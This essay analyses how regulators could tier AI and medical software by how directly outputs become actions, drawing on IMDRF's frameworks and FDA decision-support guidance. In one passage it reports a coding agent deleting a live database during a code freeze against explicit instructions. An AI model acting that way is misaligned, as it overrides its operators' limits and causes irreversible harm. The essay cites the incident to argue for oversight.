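# Regulating AI by how directly its outputs become actions

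## From a program's output to an action in the world

Governments that regulate AI usually sort systems into tiers, each with its own legal obligations. One property they could sort by is directness, meaning how few independent checks stand between an AI output and the action it leads to. A program that sets the rate of an insulin pump by itself has high directness, while one that lists treatment options for a doctor has low directness, because the doctor still has to read the list, weigh it and order something. Under this proposal, systems with fewer checks would carry heavier obligations. The lightest might only require a maker to describe the product accurately, while the heaviest is premarket review, in which a regulator or an accredited body assesses a product before the maker may sell it.

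Medical-software regulators have worked with this idea since 2014, when the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published *Software as a Medical Device*. The framework grades software by how serious the patient's condition is and by how much the software's information matters to a decision about care, from informing a clinician, through driving the next step, to treating or diagnosing. The forum offered a shared vocabulary and wrote that its categories were not a regulatory classification. The European Union's AI Act, a general AI law, applies the idea more loosely. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risk, autonomy and context. It also lets the European Commission consider how autonomously a system acts, which, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), suggests that more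 autonomous systems will more often count as high-risk.

A regulator usually has to choose the tier before anyone has used the product, so it goes by the intended purpose, which is what the maker says the product is for in its labels, instructions and claims. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts of use. That context includes the person who is supposed to look at the output before anything happens.

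### Following one output along the chain

One example in the 2014 framework is software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose from the carbohydrates in the meal, the patient's blood glucose beforehand and the exercise the patient expects to do. Suppose it recommends eight units when the right dose is four. The output is a number on a screen. The patient reads it, decides to accept it, acts on it by injecting the insulin, and then experiences the effect, a fall in blood sugar.

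Several things could stop the error before the injection. The software might block implausible doses. The patient might notice that eight is twice the usual dose, or might accept the figure but reconsider after picking up the syringe. After the injection, nobody can remove the insulin, but a patient who recognises the symptoms of low blood sugar can limit the harm by eating something sweet.

A program's output can also go to a machine instead of a person. IMDRF mentions software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor and automatically controls the background insulin dose. The output goes straight to a pump, so reading, deciding and acting happen in one step. The built-in limit and the sweet drink are still there, but nobody looks at the number first and could notice that it is odd. IMDRF calls such an output autonomous. It calls an output supervised if it takes effect without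 approval while a user watches and can step in.

Two outputs of the same program can also differ in directness. Another of IMDRF's examples is software that searches health records for patients with prediabetes, an early marker of diabetes. A clinician reviews the case of any patient who scores above a threshold, but never hears of patients who score below it. Clinicians can therefore catch the software's false alarms but not the cases it misses, although the maker can truthfully write that clinicians review what the software flags.

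Outside medicine, AI agents go furthest from producing output toward acting in the world. They pursue a goal over several steps by using tools such as browsers, code, accounts or payment systems. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists "directness of impact" as one of four traits that make a system more of an agent, and defines it as the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. The other three are working without detailed instructions, pursuing an objective, and planning over a long horizon. The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types each query, opens each paper and decides what belongs. A more agentic system takes only the topic and returns the finished document, and the user no longer sees the dozens of small choices about what to leave out.

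There is disagreement over how finely regulators can grade how directly outputs become actions. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal analysis of agentic AI, defines autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between a model's text and the execution of a function call, the instruction that makes other software do something. On that view, a system is either autonomous or not, and laws that refer to "levels" of autonomy are wrong to treat it as a matter of degree. This definition accurately describes how a system is built, but it is less helpful for judging safety. A confirmation step may stop nearly every error or hardly any, and supervision without approval falls somewhere between having that step and having none.

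### Why fewer checks might justify heavier duties

The simplest argument is that a person who reads an output may notice that it is wrong. IMDRF listed the user's ability to detect erroneous output among the factors that raise or lower the danger to patients. But how much a reader can detect depends on what they have besides the output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a real reference in a scientific paper looks the same as an invented one, and that only a search of the literature can tell them apart. It also cites a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, which readers could not detect without the judgment at hand. The fabrication came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

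That is why only independent checks count when measuring directness. A reviewer who knows only what the program displays provides little independent check. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, can weaken the check even when the reviewer has other information. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using it should treat the system as if it ran autonomously.

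Another argument for human review is that it gives the law somebody to hold responsible, but the law can hold an organisation responsible without a reviewer. Air Canada's website chatbot assured a customer that they could fly first and apply for a reduced fare later, contrary to the airline's policy. The airline argued that the chatbot itself was answerable for what it had written, but the tribunal, as Li and colleagues recount, disagreed. The airline was responsible even though no employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer. Chan and colleagues likewise insist that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility away from people. An organisation can also install a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame, and the EDPS warns against using human involvement to deflect accountability. The prospect of blame reduces harm only where it makes reviewers more careful and they have the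 time, information and authority to act on their doubts.

Delay also matters, because a colleague or a later test result can still easily correct a recommendation that is waiting for a decision. In discussing the patient's condition in its 2014 medical framework, IMDRF reasoned that users have a chance to detect erroneous recommendations when treatment is not normally urgent, but that urgency can impair their ability to reflect on the output. The delay therefore depends on the illness as well as the software, and in an emergency a user may treat advice almost as a command.

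AI agents remove most of the delay between a program's output and an action in the world. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to make no changes (Kumar, HN and colleagues, *The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026). Someone reading the agent's report afterwards would have been too late to prevent the deletion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to assess an agent's behaviour while it runs, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch its errors.

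Long tasks make this harder because mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being right when all the earlier steps were right, the chance of getting thirteen steps in a row right is about one half. Li and colleagues use that figure as an illustration and conclude that designers should spread checks along a long task and put them before irreversible actions.

### A simple model of expected harm

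A short formula holds most of this together:

**expected harm = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × severity**

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that someone stops before they take effect. Severity is the average harm from a wrong output that gets through. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito 2026), a study of institutions such as patent offices that must review a growing volume of AI-written material, uses the same product, without the severity term, to count undetected errors. Directness matters because it affects the catch rate, which is zero for outputs that no person or system checks. Delay also affects the catch rate, and it affects severity because people may still be able to undo an error they notice late.

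In a hypothetical example, a program produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2 percent are wrong, and a person reviews each one. A second program does the same job with no reviewer but is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, catch rate 90% | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Reviewed, catch rate 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |
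| Unreviewed, error rate 0.5% | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With good reviewers the first program is safer, but with poor ones it does nearly three times as much harm as the program that nobody reviews. The first program is safer only if its reviewers catch more than 75 percent of its 200 errors, because at 75 percent 50 errors remain, as many as the unreviewed program makes. This threshold rises as the unreviewed program improves. If that program's error rate fell to 0.1 percent, reviewers would have to catch more than 95 percent of the first program's errors for it to be safer.

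If the same program could run with or without a reviewer, adding the reviewer would make it safer at any catch rate above zero. The 75 percent threshold exists because the two products differ in accuracy, which a tier based on directness alone leaves out. Regulators have a reason for leaving it out, since IMDRF notes that experts have no broadly agreed method for estimating the probability of a software failure, and suggests that it can help to set that probability to 1 when estimating risk. Assuming an error rate of 1 for both products may be a sensible precaution against makers' optimistic error figures, but it makes the reviewed product come out safer at any catch rate above zero, however accurate the two products actually are.

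The 75 percent break-even catch rate assumes that errors from both programs are equally severe and that reviewers leave correct outputs alone. Errors from the unreviewed program may do more damage, because they take effect at once and nobody has time to reverse them. If each did twice the harm, the 50 errors would weigh as much as 100, and the break-even catch rate would drop to 50 percent. Reviewers also sometimes overrule correct outputs. If they did so for 1 percent of the 9,800 correct outputs, they would add 98 errors. Even with a 90 percent catch rate, the 20 errors they missed would bring the total to 118, more than double the unreviewed program's 50.

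### The catch rate as something to measure

A regulator who gives a reviewed product lighter duties than an unreviewed one is making an assumption about the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 such policies, describes the belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively as an "uninterrogated assumption". It is difficult to set one tier for a product because the catch rate depends on the workplace. The same program may have careful reviewers in one clinic and exhausted ones in the next, yet it is in the same tier in both.

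Workload alone can determine whether review catches most errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that proper review takes six minutes per output, so 10,000 outputs need 1,000 hours. If the organisation has only 400 hours of reviewers' time, and they check 40 percent of the outputs properly and approve the rest without checking them, a 90 percent catch rate on what they read becomes 36 percent overall, and 128 of the 200 errors take effect. Naito argues more generally that once volume outgrows review capacity, either some outputs go unread or each gets less attention, and detection falls in both cases. More accurate software does not necessarily reduce the number of undetected errors. If the error rate halves while the number of outputs triples, undetected errors rise by half even if the catch rate stays the same.

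An organisation's own records are a poor guide because they contain only the errors that somebody caught. In the table above, reviewers who catch 90 percent of errors would log 180, and those who catch 30 percent would log 60, so the program would look three times as reliable where review works worst. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing beforehand how many errors there are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI that writes and tests software, recommends planting faults and counting how many the reviewers find, and comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is wrong. If a program has a 2 percent error rate and reviewers reject only 0.6 percent of its outputs, they are missing most of its mistakes.

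Incident records cannot replace such tests. Among 336 events in which a generative AI system acted, Kumar and colleagues found real harm, as opposed to a demonstrated weakness, in 8 percent of those involving assistants, 8 percent for systems that needed approval, 24 percent for semi-autonomous systems and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones. These figures are not strong support for tiers by directness, because the registry does not count systems in use and the groups contain different kinds of events. Only two events in the approval group were field attacks or spontaneous failures, compared with 33 in the fully autonomous group. The rest were researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which seldom involve real harm. The same registry could even be used to support the opposite conclusion. Across its full catalogue, 86 percent of the 36 events in which a person acted on an AI output involved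 real harm, compared with 33 percent of the 380 in which the system itself acted. Neither comparison shows how many errors a reviewer would have stopped.

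## The medical-software scale of inform, drive, and treat or diagnose

Medical-device rules traditionally grade a product by how far it enters the body, what energy or substances it delivers, how close it comes to sensitive organs and how long it stays in use. Software that runs on a phone or a hospital server can harm patients indirectly, through information that a person or another machine acts on, so IMDRF proposed in 2014 to grade it by what the information is for.

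IMDRF's documents are not binding, and each regulator decides for itself whether to implement them. IMDRF continues the work of an earlier regulators' group, the Global Harmonization Task Force. It promotes convergence, which its strategic plan for 2026–2030 defines as a voluntary process that makes countries' requirements more alike (IMDRF, 2025). Its membership grew from 17 to 47 under the previous five-year plan.

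The 2014 document, N12 in the forum's numbering, categorizes products by how much their information could affect a patient. The categories are not a regulatory classification and impose no legal duties. IMDRF compared them to the numbered classes for laser protection, and wrote that regulators would need to do further work before using the framework in regulation.

In a September 2026 progress report, IMDRF (2026) listed seven members, including the EU, China and Australia, that said they had implemented N12 in full. Five others reported partial implementation, among them the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reproduces the framework in *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*. These are the regulators' own descriptions, and "in full" does not mean that a country's legal classes match N12's categories. According to *Impact of the Regulatory Framework on Medical Device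 Software Manufacturers*, each jurisdiction has aligned its rules with the framework in its own way, and the EU's are much stricter.

### Three levels, three states and four categories

One half of the scale is the significance of the software's information to a decision about care. IMDRF distinguishes three levels:

- **Inform.** The output will not trigger an immediate or near-term action. The software may list treatment options, or gather data about a patient, a drug or a disease in one place.
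- **Drive.** Someone will use the output to guide the next test or treatment. This level covers aids to diagnosis, support for using a drug or device safely, triage, and the identification of early signs of disease.
- **Treat or diagnose.** Someone will use the output to act immediately or soon, or the software will provide therapy through a connected device, a drug or some other means. Diagnosing includes screening for a disease and detecting it.

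The other half is the state of the patient's condition. A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration, or to limit a threat to public health. It is serious if accuracy is vital to avoid an unnecessary intervention such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment is important to prevent irreversible harm. Treatment for a serious condition is not normally urgent. In a non-serious condition, accuracy is important but not critical to preventing irreversible harm, typically because the illness progresses slowly and needs only minor treatment.

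Together the level and the state give a category from I, the lowest impact on the patient or public health, to IV, the highest.

| State of the condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Each category in the grid can be calculated by adding two numbers and subtracting 2. The first number is the software's level, from 1 for inform to 3 for treat or diagnose, and the second is the patient's state, from 1 for non-serious to 3 for critical. The only exception is software that informs about a non-serious condition, where the result is zero and IMDRF assigns Category I. One step closer to action therefore counts as much as one step in the gravity of the illness. For example, software that treats a non-serious condition is in the same category as software that only supplies background information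 about a critical one.

Expected harm is a product of several factors. Adding ranks gives the same order as multiplying the factors only if every step on either scale multiplies the harm by about the same amount. IMDRF offers no figures to show that moving from inform to drive raises expected harm as much as moving from serious to critical, and it describes the categories only as relative to one another.

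### Placing products on the grid

The maker first writes a definition statement covering the significance of the information, the state of the condition and the software's core functions. Only the first two affect the category.

One of IMDRF's examples is software that analyses brain images of patients with acute stroke. A drug that dissolves clots can save the brain if the stroke comes from a blocked vessel, but it can worsen the bleeding if the stroke comes from a bleed. Doctors choose the treatment based on the analysis, so the software belongs at the treat-or-diagnose level. The situation is critical because the patient is fragile, the condition threatens life and time is short, which puts the software in Category IV.

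Radiation treatment planning software uses a patient's data to calculate the settings of a radiation machine for that person's tumour. The state is again critical, because the cancer may be fatal and needs major treatment. But IMDRF places the software in Category III because the plan supports the safe and effective use of another device, which is part of its definition of driving care. An assessor could argue for Category IV, since the definition of treating includes treatment "by connecting to other medical devices" and the settings go to a machine that irradiates the patient. The lower category makes sense if specialists check the plan before anyone switches the machine on, but IMDRF does not mention such a check in its example.

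The mealtime insulin calculator is in Category II. IMDRF considers it an aid to treatment, so it drives care, and considers the condition serious rather than critical because treatment is not normally urgent. The "drive" level is open to doubt here too, because a patient who has just calculated a dose will usually inject it within minutes, which sounds like an immediate or near-term action. At the treat-or-diagnose level, the calculator would be in Category III.

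The scale works best on a pair of programs for skin lesions. One maps a lesion's growth pattern and identifies it as malignant or benign. The other takes pictures and tracks growth to supplement the other information a clinician uses to make a diagnosis. Both address the same possible disease, but the first is in Category IV because it gives the diagnosis, and the second is in Category III because it contributes to one. The difference is reasonable because a clinician with other evidence is more likely to notice a mistake. However, it also gives makers a reason to describe a product as a supplement, even if many clinicians will accept its result without checking it against other evidence.

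### Mixed uses, lay users and modules

If a maker says a product is suitable for several conditions, it takes the highest category that applies to any of them. IMDRF's example is software that combines test results to recommend diagnoses concerning kidney function, cardiac risk and anaemia. Because some of these conditions are serious, the whole product is in Category II, although its uses for any that are not serious would be in Category I on their own. The rule prevents makers from using a harmless application to lower the category of a dangerous one, but it covers only the uses they write down.

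Under another rule, a serious condition counts as critical if lay users (people without medical training) use the software without support from specialised professionals. This raises the software's category by one step at every level, presumably because lay users are less able to recognise a wrong output.

The rule is hard to apply even to IMDRF's own examples. Diabetic patients use the insulin calculator themselves. If they count as unsupported, the calculator moves from Category II to III, and to IV if it also counts as treating rather than driving. IMDRF leaves it at II, perhaps because it assumes that a doctor or nurse supervises the patient's diabetes care in general. That supervision does not help a patient when the calculator shows a wrong dose before dinner. The framework does not specify how readily available the professional has to be.

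Finally, software keeps its own category when it exchanges data with other products or becomes a module in a larger system. Suppose one program measures tumours on scans and another uses the measurements to suggest a drug dose. At first a clinician checks each measurement and types it into the dosing program. Then the hospital connects the two programs, and nobody checks the measurements any more. The measuring program's output now affects the dose more directly, but its category stays the same as long as its maker's definition statement does. The combined system could have a category too if somebody wrote a definition statement for it. The same difficulty arises with chains of AI agents.

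The module rule is still reasonable, because a maker cannot know every system its customers will build the product into, and a category that changed with each installation would be useless before sale. IMDRF does require makers to reassess the category when they change the software in a way that alters the definition statement, but in the hospital example the customer made the change.

### Where the levels blur

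The scale puts "treat" and "diagnose" at the same level, which may seem strange because a diagnosis is not an action. The sharpest contrast is between the stroke software, whose analysis leads to treatment only through a doctor, and another of IMDRF's examples, which uses a phone's microphone to detect interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper. No one checks the detection before the tone sounds, because the only person present is asleep. Both programs are still at the treat-or-diagnose level, and the sleep program is in the lower category, III, because the condition is less urgent.

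IMDRF's grouping is easier to defend as a measure of how soon and how surely an action follows the software's output. If software wrongly rules out a bleed, a stroke team may have no time for another test that could reveal the error. A final diagnosis can therefore commit a patient to a treatment almost as firmly as an automatic device does. But the two may still differ greatly in how often someone catches an error, because a radiologist can look at the same images and disagree with the software, whereas the sleeper has no way to reject the tone.

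As a result, the scale has no separate place for software that acts alone. Of the six examples at the treat-or-diagnose level, the four in Category IV diagnose or screen, and the other two provide therapy. N12 also excludes software that drives or controls a hardware device, such as the program that runs an infusion pump's motor or a pacemaker's closed loop, so the scale leaves out some of the most direct medical software. An FDA discussion paper published in August 2026 distinguishes directing a user from acting autonomously, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

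The boundaries below the top level are no clearer. "Screening" for a disease belongs to treat or diagnose, but identifying its "early signs" belongs to drive, and many programs could fit either description. A similar problem arises with software that uses wearable sensors to monitor elderly patients with several chronic illnesses and notifies caregivers when it identifies a racing heart or signs of a respiratory infection. IMDRF puts this software under inform, in Category I. But spotting signs of an infection sounds like identifying early signs of disease, which would make it drive and put it in Category II, or in Category III if the caregivers are lay people without professional support.

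Two careful assessors could therefore place one of the framework's own examples two categories apart. This matters little while the categories carry no duties, but a law that copies the wording would be ambiguous too. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, which examines a European plan to write the distinction between informing and driving into law, calls the dividing lines vague and predicts inconsistent decisions.

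### How far the reviewer counts

IMDRF listed sixteen aspects of clinical use that can affect patient safety. They include the user's ability to detect errors, the user's reliance on the output, the transparency of the software and the strength of the clinical evidence behind it. But only some of these aspects are apparent from a product's intended purpose, so IMDRF condensed the list into the two factors of the grid. Aspects outside those factors, it wrote, "do not influence the determination of the category". *Implementing the human right to science*, an analysis of how regulators govern AI in healthcare, notes that transparency is among the important considerations left out.

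The category accounts only indirectly for how much users rely on the software and whether they can detect its errors. The level reflects how much of the decision the maker assigns to the software, and the lay-user rule reflects the user's expertise. The state of the condition captures urgency, which matters because IMDRF assumes that users can detect wrong recommendations when treatment can wait. IMDRF assumes the same for non-serious conditions because their treatment is normally non-invasive. This second inference is weaker, since a non-invasive treatment may be easier to stop but does not make a wrong recommendation easier to recognise.

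The category therefore reflects an assumption about what a typical user could notice, rather than evidence of what a particular product's users do notice. Suppose two makers sell software that helps clinicians diagnose an irregular heartbeat, which IMDRF places in Category II. One program displays the heart tracing beside its conclusion, and the other displays only the conclusion. Both programs stay in Category II even if clinicians catch 80 percent of errors with the first and only 20 percent with the second.

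IMDRF does warn elsewhere in N12 that users may stop questioning inaccurate output once they are used to the software, and it adds that information about an algorithm's limits can help them challenge it. This is advice to makers about design and instructions, and whether a maker follows it does not affect the software's category.

### What the 2025 document adds

By 2024 the working group behind N12 thought its documents needed refining. *SaMD Working Group Update* (Jacobs, 2024) explained that the pace of technology had tested them and that a new document would build on N12 without replacing it. That document, N81, appeared in January 2025. It covers all medical device software, including programs inside hardware such as automatic insulin pumps. IMDRF wrote it to help people describe software precisely under whatever classification their law prescribes, and it sets no classes itself.

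N81 describes outputs by when they arrive in the course of care. Triage comes early, outlining an organ on a scan comes midway, and a proposed dose comes late. IMDRF's late examples also include second checks on a diagnosis and automatic insulin control. A late output can therefore be very direct or barely direct, depending on whether a person has already formed a view.

Makers should also describe the software's role in the workflow, especially whether it adds to current practice or replaces part of it. IMDRF compares two uses of software that relieves pain. Cancer patients use it alongside prescribed painkillers, and osteoarthritis patients use it because they cannot take other pain medication. IMDRF says the risk could be higher for the osteoarthritis patients because they have nothing else if the software fails. N12 has no way to record this difference, because both uses are treatment.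 An assessor who looked at the underlying disease might even put the cancer patients' use in the higher category.

It also matters whether the output goes to a person or to another device, and whether anyone is in between. IMDRF suggests asking whether the output is the only information needed to drive the next action, which is close to asking whether any independent check remains.

The most useful addition for measuring directness is a scale with four degrees of autonomy.

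| Degree | What happens to the output | Who can stop an error before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | A user considers it when making a decision | The user |
| Supervised | It takes effect without approval while a user watches | The user, if quick enough |
| Conditionally autonomous | Some outputs take effect without a user and others go to one | The user, but only for outputs that reach them |
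| Autonomous | It takes effect without any user intervention | No user |

A high degree of autonomy does not by itself determine how risky a program is. The prediabetes program that shows clinicians only the patients above a threshold is conditionally autonomous, and IMDRF acknowledged that patients the program misses might come to harm much later. But IMDRF judged that the program's risks might not have a notably high impact, because the condition is not urgent and other data from routine care could reveal the symptoms.

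Applying these degrees to the examples from N12 shows that its categories depend little on autonomy. The stroke software in Category IV is non-autonomous because doctors decide on the treatment, and the insulin calculator in Category II is also non-autonomous. The sleep program fits the definition of autonomous, yet it falls between them in Category III.

The degree of autonomy also depends on whose intervention counts. The insulin calculator is non-autonomous from the patient's point of view, but no clinician considers the dose before the injection. IMDRF therefore recommends describing autonomy for clinical users, and asks whether the person in the loop is a health professional. Involving a professional does not always make software safer. In an example about heart-failure data, adding a clinician to the intended users may reduce some hazards because the clinician is trained to interpret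 the trends, but the software must then present its information adequately to two very different groups.

N81 does not fully settle how a clinician's review should affect a product's risk category. IMDRF advises makers to categorise risk before they introduce risk controls, the measures that reduce a danger. A clinician's review therefore makes the product less autonomous if it is part of the intended purpose, but the assessment should disregard the same review if the maker adds it later as a safeguard. The clinician may do identical work in both cases, so the outcome can depend on where in the file the maker mentions the review.

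IMDRF doubts that completely rigid categories are possible or beneficial for every function, disease and user, and declines to prescribe a single correct category for any device. It reports that six members, including the EU, the US and Japan, have implemented N81 in full. Jacobs named a new risk framework as a possible next step, but IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (2026), from March, still listed N12 among the group's published documents. The group's current project was guidance on how makers may plan software changes in advance.

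## How the US regulator separates advice from direction

In the United States, the difference between advising a doctor and directing one can determine whether the FDA regulates a program. Congress made this distinction in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed some clinical decision support (software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care) from the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside the definition is not subject to premarket review or the FDA's other device rules.

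Software qualifies only if its maker intends it to meet four criteria. The agency's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives its current interpretation of them.

| Criterion | What the maker must intend |
|---|---|
| Input | The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-type tests, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body |
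| Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines |
| Recommendation | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition |
| Independent review | The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient |

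Medical software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device. Under the Act, software is therefore either a device or not, whereas IMDRF has four categories. The seriousness of the patient's condition is not a criterion and matters only through exceptions. The exclusion does not cover software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of devices, and the health secretary can bring a function back under the rules after finding that it would probably have serious adverse effects on health.

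Congress did not define when software merely supports a decision, or what a professional needs to review a recommendation independently. The FDA has defined both differently in successive versions of its guidance. The guidance does not bind makers, but it shows them which products the agency expects to pursue.

### Four versions of the line

The FDA's main test in its first draft, in December 2017, was independent review. A professional had to be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that this test treated software for the common cold and software for cancer alike. Many commenters complained that the draft ignored how much harm a malfunction could do.

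The FDA responded in September 2019 with a second draft that borrowed IMDRF's grid. Lenz (2019) explained in *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* that only software that informs a clinician would count as decision support. Software that drives care, treats or diagnoses would remain a device. For software that informs, how the FDA would treat it depended on the patient's condition, the user and whether the user could review the basis for the recommendation.

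| Condition | Can the user review the basis? | Health professional as user | Patient or caregiver as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or serious | Yes | Not a device | Regulated device |
| Critical or serious | No | Regulated device | Regulated device |
| Non-serious | Yes | Not a device | Device, rules not enforced |
| Non-serious | No | Device, rules not enforced | Regulated device |

This was the closest the FDA came to using IMDRF's levels as a legal boundary for decision support. Ropes & Gray doubted that the boundary matched the Act. IMDRF's definition of driving care includes aiding and guiding decisions, but guiding a decision doesn't always seem to go beyond "supporting" it. A ranked list of treatments, for example, plausibly does both.

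The final guidance of September 2022 dropped the approach. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the FDA deleted a five-page section on IMDRF's framework and kept only a reference to it as further reading. The agency now looked at the form of the output, so a list of options could qualify as a recommendation but a single specific answer could not. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote a passage that also treated software producing risk scores for a specific disease as a device. Software for time-critical decisions also failed the recommendation criterion.

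On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed this position. It still interprets the Act to mean that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails the recommendation criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency will use enforcement discretion, meaning that it will not enforce the device rules. It also removed the passage about risk scores and listed several such scores among the products against which it will not enforce the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the result for developers is the same as an exemption, except that the FDA can withdraw its discretion later.

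The agency also moved its discussion of automation bias and time pressure from the recommendation criterion to the independent-review criterion. It reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions, although several of its examples still cite both criteria. The law firm Covington notes that software for time-critical decisions remains regulated as before. The new placement is still more logical, because a patient being in danger doesn't change whether the software is giving advice, but a doctor who must act within minutes may have no chance to check that advice.

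### Pairs on either side of the line

The FDA explains its enforcement discretion by describing products it will leave alone, then changing one feature of each to produce a device it will regulate. In the March 2026 webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) identified the criterion that each changed product fails.

| FDA will not enforce the rules | FDA will regulate | Criterion the variant fails |
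|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours | Independent review |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Independent review |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Independent review |
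| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and recommends a diagnosis | Also analyses the image | Input |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |

The cardiovascular program uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It outputs a single prediction, so it fails the recommendation criterion, but the FDA does not intend to act. A doctor who sees a high long-term risk can repeat the blood pressure reading, ask about family history and consider whether the prediction fits the patient. If the program predicts an event within 24 hours, the doctor may have to decide at once whether to admit the patient. The inputs could be identical in both cases, but the shorter delay between the output and the action in the second case leaves less chance of catching an error.

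But the period a forecast covers only roughly indicates how soon someone must act on it. A transplant team may use a 90-day forecast weeks before an operation. The FDA also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, without mentioning a forecast period. Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear which period would qualify a cardiovascular forecast for discretion. A maker whose program forecasts seven days ahead has no example to follow.

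The back-pain program assigns each patient either to conservative treatment or to a surgical specialist. Both options suit some patients, and the software is meant to determine which one suits each patient. To know that "only one option is clinically appropriate", the maker would need to know that the software had chosen correctly. Covington notes that the FDA does not define the phrase. The phrase fits the cardiovascular program even less well, because a risk estimate is not a treatment option. In practice, the FDA seems willing to accept a single answer when the data are conventional and the doctor has time.

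To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and the required data, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and alert the user to missing or unexpected data. Its examples include two programs, one for chemotherapy and one for depression, that rank approved drugs using a patient's diagnosis and demographics and the outcomes reported in clinical studies. Only the depression program is a device, because it doesn't give doctors the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient, as the chemotherapy program does.

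Software for a potentially fatal disease can therefore be exempt while similar software for depression is not, because the test considers whether the doctor can check the output and ignores how much harm an error would do. The test also requires only that the doctor have the opportunity to check. The chemotherapy program would still qualify if a busy oncologist never opened a single study report. Developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but the FDA sets no minimum for the share of errors that doctors must catch.

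### Why images and signals make software a device

Software that analyses a medical image fails the input criterion, no matter how tentative its output is. One of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks possible diagnoses of an abnormality based on its appearance in an image. A ranked list for a doctor would normally meet the recommendation criterion, but this program is a device because of its input. A picture taken for non-medical reasons also counts as a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose.

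Whether software that interprets measurements is a device depends on how often the measurements are taken. A single blood glucose lab result is medical information, whereas readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. It counts hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern, but allows software to interpret a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggest several intravenous fluids. Software that examines five consecutive intervals between heartbeats is a device even if it only notes a possible irregularity and recommends another test.

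The same distinction applies to cancer software. A program that lists approved treatments for a mutation does not count as a device if a clinician enters the mutation from an FDA-authorised lung-cancer test, but a program that reads a file of the patient's genetic variants and recommends approved treatments itself does.

Congress wrote the input criterion into the Act, and the FDA notes that it has long regulated such products. The criterion can also be defended on safety grounds, because a doctor who is told only that a heartbeat is irregular cannot verify this without the tracing. By contrast, another device or a trained person has already interpreted the raw data behind a laboratory value or a radiologist's report before decision-support software receives it.

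But the input criterion measures how close the software is to the raw data, while directness depends on how close it is to the action. A radiologist can look at the same scan as the software and reject its suggestion, while a family doctor may find a risk score much harder to check. The criterion can therefore put heavier rules on the program that is easier to check. Time pressure can also make software a device when its inputs alone would not. For example, software that reads only a radiologist's report is a device if it tells the doctor whether to start a specific drug for a suspected stroke.

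### Why software for patients remains a device

The recommendation criterion covers only advice to health professionals, whom the FDA defines as people licensed, registered or certified to provide care. Software that advises patients or their caregivers is therefore a device even if they can review the basis for its advice. IMDRF raises the category of some software by one step when lay users use it without support, whereas under the Act no patient-facing decision support qualifies for this exemption.

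The FDA's examples also include the mealtime insulin calculator from IMDRF's framework. The FDA considers it a device because its user is a patient and the dosing decision is time-critical. IMDRF considered treatment not normally urgent, but it was describing the disease, while the FDA was describing the moment before an injection, which is more relevant to whether anyone catches a wrong dose.

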